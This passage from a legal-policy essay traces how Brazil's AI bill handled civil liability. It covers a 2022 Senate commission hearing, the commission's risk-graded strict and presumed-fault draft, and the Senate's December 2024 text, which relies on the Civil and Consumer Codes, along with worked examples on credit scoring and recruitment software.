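Sampaio contrasted a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends medical treatment. If forced to choose one rule for the companies behind both products, she would choose strict liability. But she did not see how one rule could cover both the car's owner and the doctor. The doctor still decides on the treatment and comes under the Consumer Code's exception for independent professionals. The car's owner would probably be strictly liable, because the Superior Court of Justice already holds owners of ordinary cars liable when they lend them to someone who drives carelessly.

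Rosenvald drew an analogy with the rules on employers' liability. If a company is liable for a human assistant, he asked, why should it not be liable when it outsources the same duties to an algorithm and benefits from doing so? Frazão makes a similar comparison with outsourcing, but Rosenvald went on to conclude that the company should be strictly liable. The weak point of his analogy is that it is unclear what would count as wrongful conduct by a machine.

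Danilo Doneda, one of the moderators, asked whether the bill should deal with liability at all. Schreiber answered "no way", arguing that useful rules would have to be so specific that liability would dominate the bill. Mulholland thought the debate was immature and called including the subject harmful. Sampaio objected that specialists in other fields tend to write bad liability rules, citing the industrial property law, which in her view confuses lost profits with unjust enrichment. Rosenvald was less categorical and would accept a list of high-risk activities if the authorities kept it up to date.

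Their agreement is some evidence for their view, but all four panelists came from the same field, and Sampaio said that a specialist in a particular AI sector might disagree. Their case for leaving the law alone also depends on judges using the existing rules. Mulholland acknowledged that courts have seldom applied the activity-risk clause, though scholars have written a great deal about it.

The transcript lists Frazão among the members attending remotely, but she asked no questions during this panel. Clara Iglesias Keller was the only member besides the two moderators who did. She asked how anyone would prove harm from opaque systems that affect people collectively. Mulholland and Sampaio both replied that causation would be harder to prove than harm. Rosenvald recommended collective actions, citing a case in which prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro sued a company for setting prices and blocking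 offers based on customers' location. Trade secrecy was an obstacle in that case, and he thought a collective action could overcome it more easily than individual claims.

### The Commission's two tracks

The Commission delivered its draft on 6 December 2022. It followed the panel in dropping the preference for fault, but departed from it by including a chapter on liability. In the memorandum that opens Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the members explained that they had graded liability by risk, as they had the other duties in the draft.

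Under the draft, developers and deployers must fully repair any financial or moral harm they cause, whether individual or collective, however autonomous the system is. They are strictly liable for harm from high-risk and excessive-risk systems "to the extent of each one's participation in the damage". Excessive-risk uses are those the draft bans, such as giving people a universal score that decides their access to goods, services and public policies. For all other systems, developers and deployers are presumed to be at fault.

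This resembles the European approach that Mulholland had described at the hearing, with strict liability for high risks and presumed fault for medium ones. She found it interesting but premature for Brazil.

Ordinary credit scoring falls outside the ban on universal scores, but article 17 of the draft lists credit rating among high-risk uses. The lender that wrongly refused a loan because someone with the same name had defaulted would therefore be strictly liable, even if it had tested the scoring model carefully. The amount it would owe is less clear. It would owe only its R$3,000 share if "to the extent of each one's participation" limits what the applicant can claim from each company, but the full R$10,000 if the phrase only governs how the companies split the compensation among themselves afterwards.

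The second reading seems better because the draft provides for full repair. The first would also be odd, because victims of the more dangerous systems would have an easier claim but might recover less money than victims of lower-risk systems. The draft attaches the phrase only to the strict track, so lower-risk systems would fall under the Civil Code's general rule, which makes those who jointly cause harm jointly and severally liable. In the loan case, the applicant can also rely on other laws, because article 29 keeps the Consumer Code in force for consumer claims, and the credit-register law already provides for joint and several liability over incorrect data.

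The draft's defences are narrow. Under article 28, a company avoids liability by proving that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond its control. Unlike a manufacturer under the Consumer Code, the developer of a high-risk system cannot avoid liability by proving that the product had no defect. If a diagnostic program missed a tumour that no program on the market could have found, a Consumer Code claim might fail, but the draft's strict liability rule could still make the developer pay, provided the patient proved that the miss caused harm.

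The doctor's case is harder and supports Sampaio's warning. Medical diagnosis is also on the high-risk list, so a doctor who uses the program in private practice is arguably a deployer and strictly liable, despite the Consumer Code's exception. Article 29 preserves the Code but adds that the AI law's other rules still apply, so both sides could cite the article.

### Frazão's part in the draft

The final report lists Frazão as a member, and the memorandum presents the text as a collective effort by all 18. In a speech of thanks transcribed by the Senado Federal, the speaker credited several chapters to the working group coordinators, who were Doneda, Keller, Miriam Wimmer, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente. The speaker then thanked Frazão and other members for taking a very active part in the discussions and drafting.

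So she contributed to the Commission's work, but the speech does not connect her to the liability chapter. Members of such commissions often accept articles they would have written differently. The two tracks fit her later view that regulation should treat different risks differently, but many people who work on AI regulation share that view. It also doesn't show whether she wanted strict liability, presumed fault or no liability chapter.

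### What the Senate changed

In 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the Commission's text as Bill 2338/2023. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) kept the two tracks in article 27, the defences in article 28 and the reference to the Consumer Code in article 29. That August, at Pacheco's request, the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the AI bills, according to the report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

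Gomes presented a new version of the bill on 28 November 2024. It still faced resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta, Brasil de Fato reported. The committee, which had received almost 200 amendments, approved the text without a recorded vote after the party groups reached a deal. The full Senate passed it on 10 December (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

The Senate's text still grades AI systems by risk, but the grade no longer determines which kind of liability applies. Consumer claims fall under the Consumer Code (Article 35), and other claims fall under the Civil Code and special statutes (Article 36). Article 36 also requires judges to consider how autonomous the system is, how risky it is and whether a liability regime already exists for the kind of party involved. Under this last criterion, a doctor would remain liable only for fault.

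Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome. The article refers to the requirements of liability in general, so a victim could invoke it for causation as well as fault. Under the Commission's strict liability regime, the victim had to prove causation, which Mulholland and Sampaio had considered the harder problem, so the Senate's version may be more generous to victims on this point.

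The loan applicant would notice little difference between the versions, because consumer and credit law protect borrowers under all of them. A job applicant has no such protection. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects a candidate, who can prove the error and the loss, and the employer can prove that it took due care:

| Version | Rule outside consumer law | Does the careful employer pay? |
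|---|---|---|
| Bill 21/2020 | Preference for fault-based liability | Probably not |
| Commission's draft and Bill 2338/2023 as introduced | Strict for high-risk systems, presumed fault for the rest | Yes, because recruitment is on the high-risk list |
| Senate text of December 2024 | Civil Code and special statutes, in light of autonomy and risk | Only if the court applies the activity-risk clause or another strict rule |

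The Senate's text relies on the Civil Code, which Congress is considering changing in a separate reform. Any change to the Code's general liability rules would also apply to AI cases, even if the AI law itself were not amended.

### Was dropping the two tracks a mistake?

Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, calls the loss of the two-track scheme a setback for protecting victims and preventing harm, although she told the Commission in 2022 that the bill should not touch liability. The two views can be reconciled, since she objected in 2022 partly because the debate was too young, and four years have passed. Still, the Senate's solution is fairly close to what she and the other specialists recommended at the hearing.

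Her criticism is strongest on predictability. Under the Commission's draft, an employer buying recruitment software could see from the high-risk list that it would have to pay for wrongful rejections. It could then insure itself, demand guarantees from the developer or decide not to buy. Under article 36, the employer has to guess how a court will weigh autonomy and risk, and the first rulings may take years. Mulholland herself argued at the hearing that strict liability helps industry because companies know their risks in advance.

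Schreiber's 2022 argument is probably the best defence of the Senate. A risk list drawn up for regulators is a crude basis for compensation, since it would put a hospital's triage system and a small firm's CV filter under the same rule. But the argument doesn't help much if judges keep ignoring the activity-risk clause, and article 36 doesn't specify when they should apply it.

Filipe Medon, the other moderator in 2022, asked the panel about the familiar objection that strict liability holds back innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Code in 1990, and that products and services had developed anyway. Sampaio agreed that strict liability would not hold back innovation. The comparison supports this view only weakly, because nobody knows which products companies would have launched under a milder law.

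Civil-society groups have put more emphasis on discrimination. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), a paper by a coalition of digital-rights organisations, calls regulation essential to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination, and asks for transparency and diversity from the design stage. Compensation alone is a poor way to prevent such discrimination, because a rejected candidate who never learns that software made the decision will not sue, whichever liability rule applies. The Commission's draft tried to address this with rights to information and to contest decisions, and with a public database of impact assessments that could also have given claimants evidence.

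### Waiting for the Chamber

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate passed it. If the deputies amend it, it goes back to the Senate, so the two houses have a reason to agree on a text first. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026, saying the deputies were still working on their version and had to talk to the Senate before going further. By mid-July Congress had put the matter off until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). At the start of October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, Senado Notícias, 2026).

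The elections did not bring a quick decision. On 11 November the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called regulation the great challenge and asked for flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates, because ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology. *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (Borges, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we cannot delegate to the machine" what is our own responsibility. This seems similar to Frazão's view of company directors, but Ribeiro was speaking about values in general and did not say who should compensate victims. Flexibility is harder to defend for liability than for technical standards, because the rule a company relies on when it deploys a system should still apply when a victim's case reaches court.

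Humberto Ribeiro, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the rapporteur of hollowing out AI regulation while supporting tax breaks for big technology companies (Prado 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). The accusation concerns regulation as a whole, not the liability articles. The same report, dated 27 November, also mentions a vote planned for 1 December on a separate bill to give CADE more power over digital platforms. The AI bill was still awaiting a vote in the Chamber, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's software has to rely on the law as it stood before the Commission first met.
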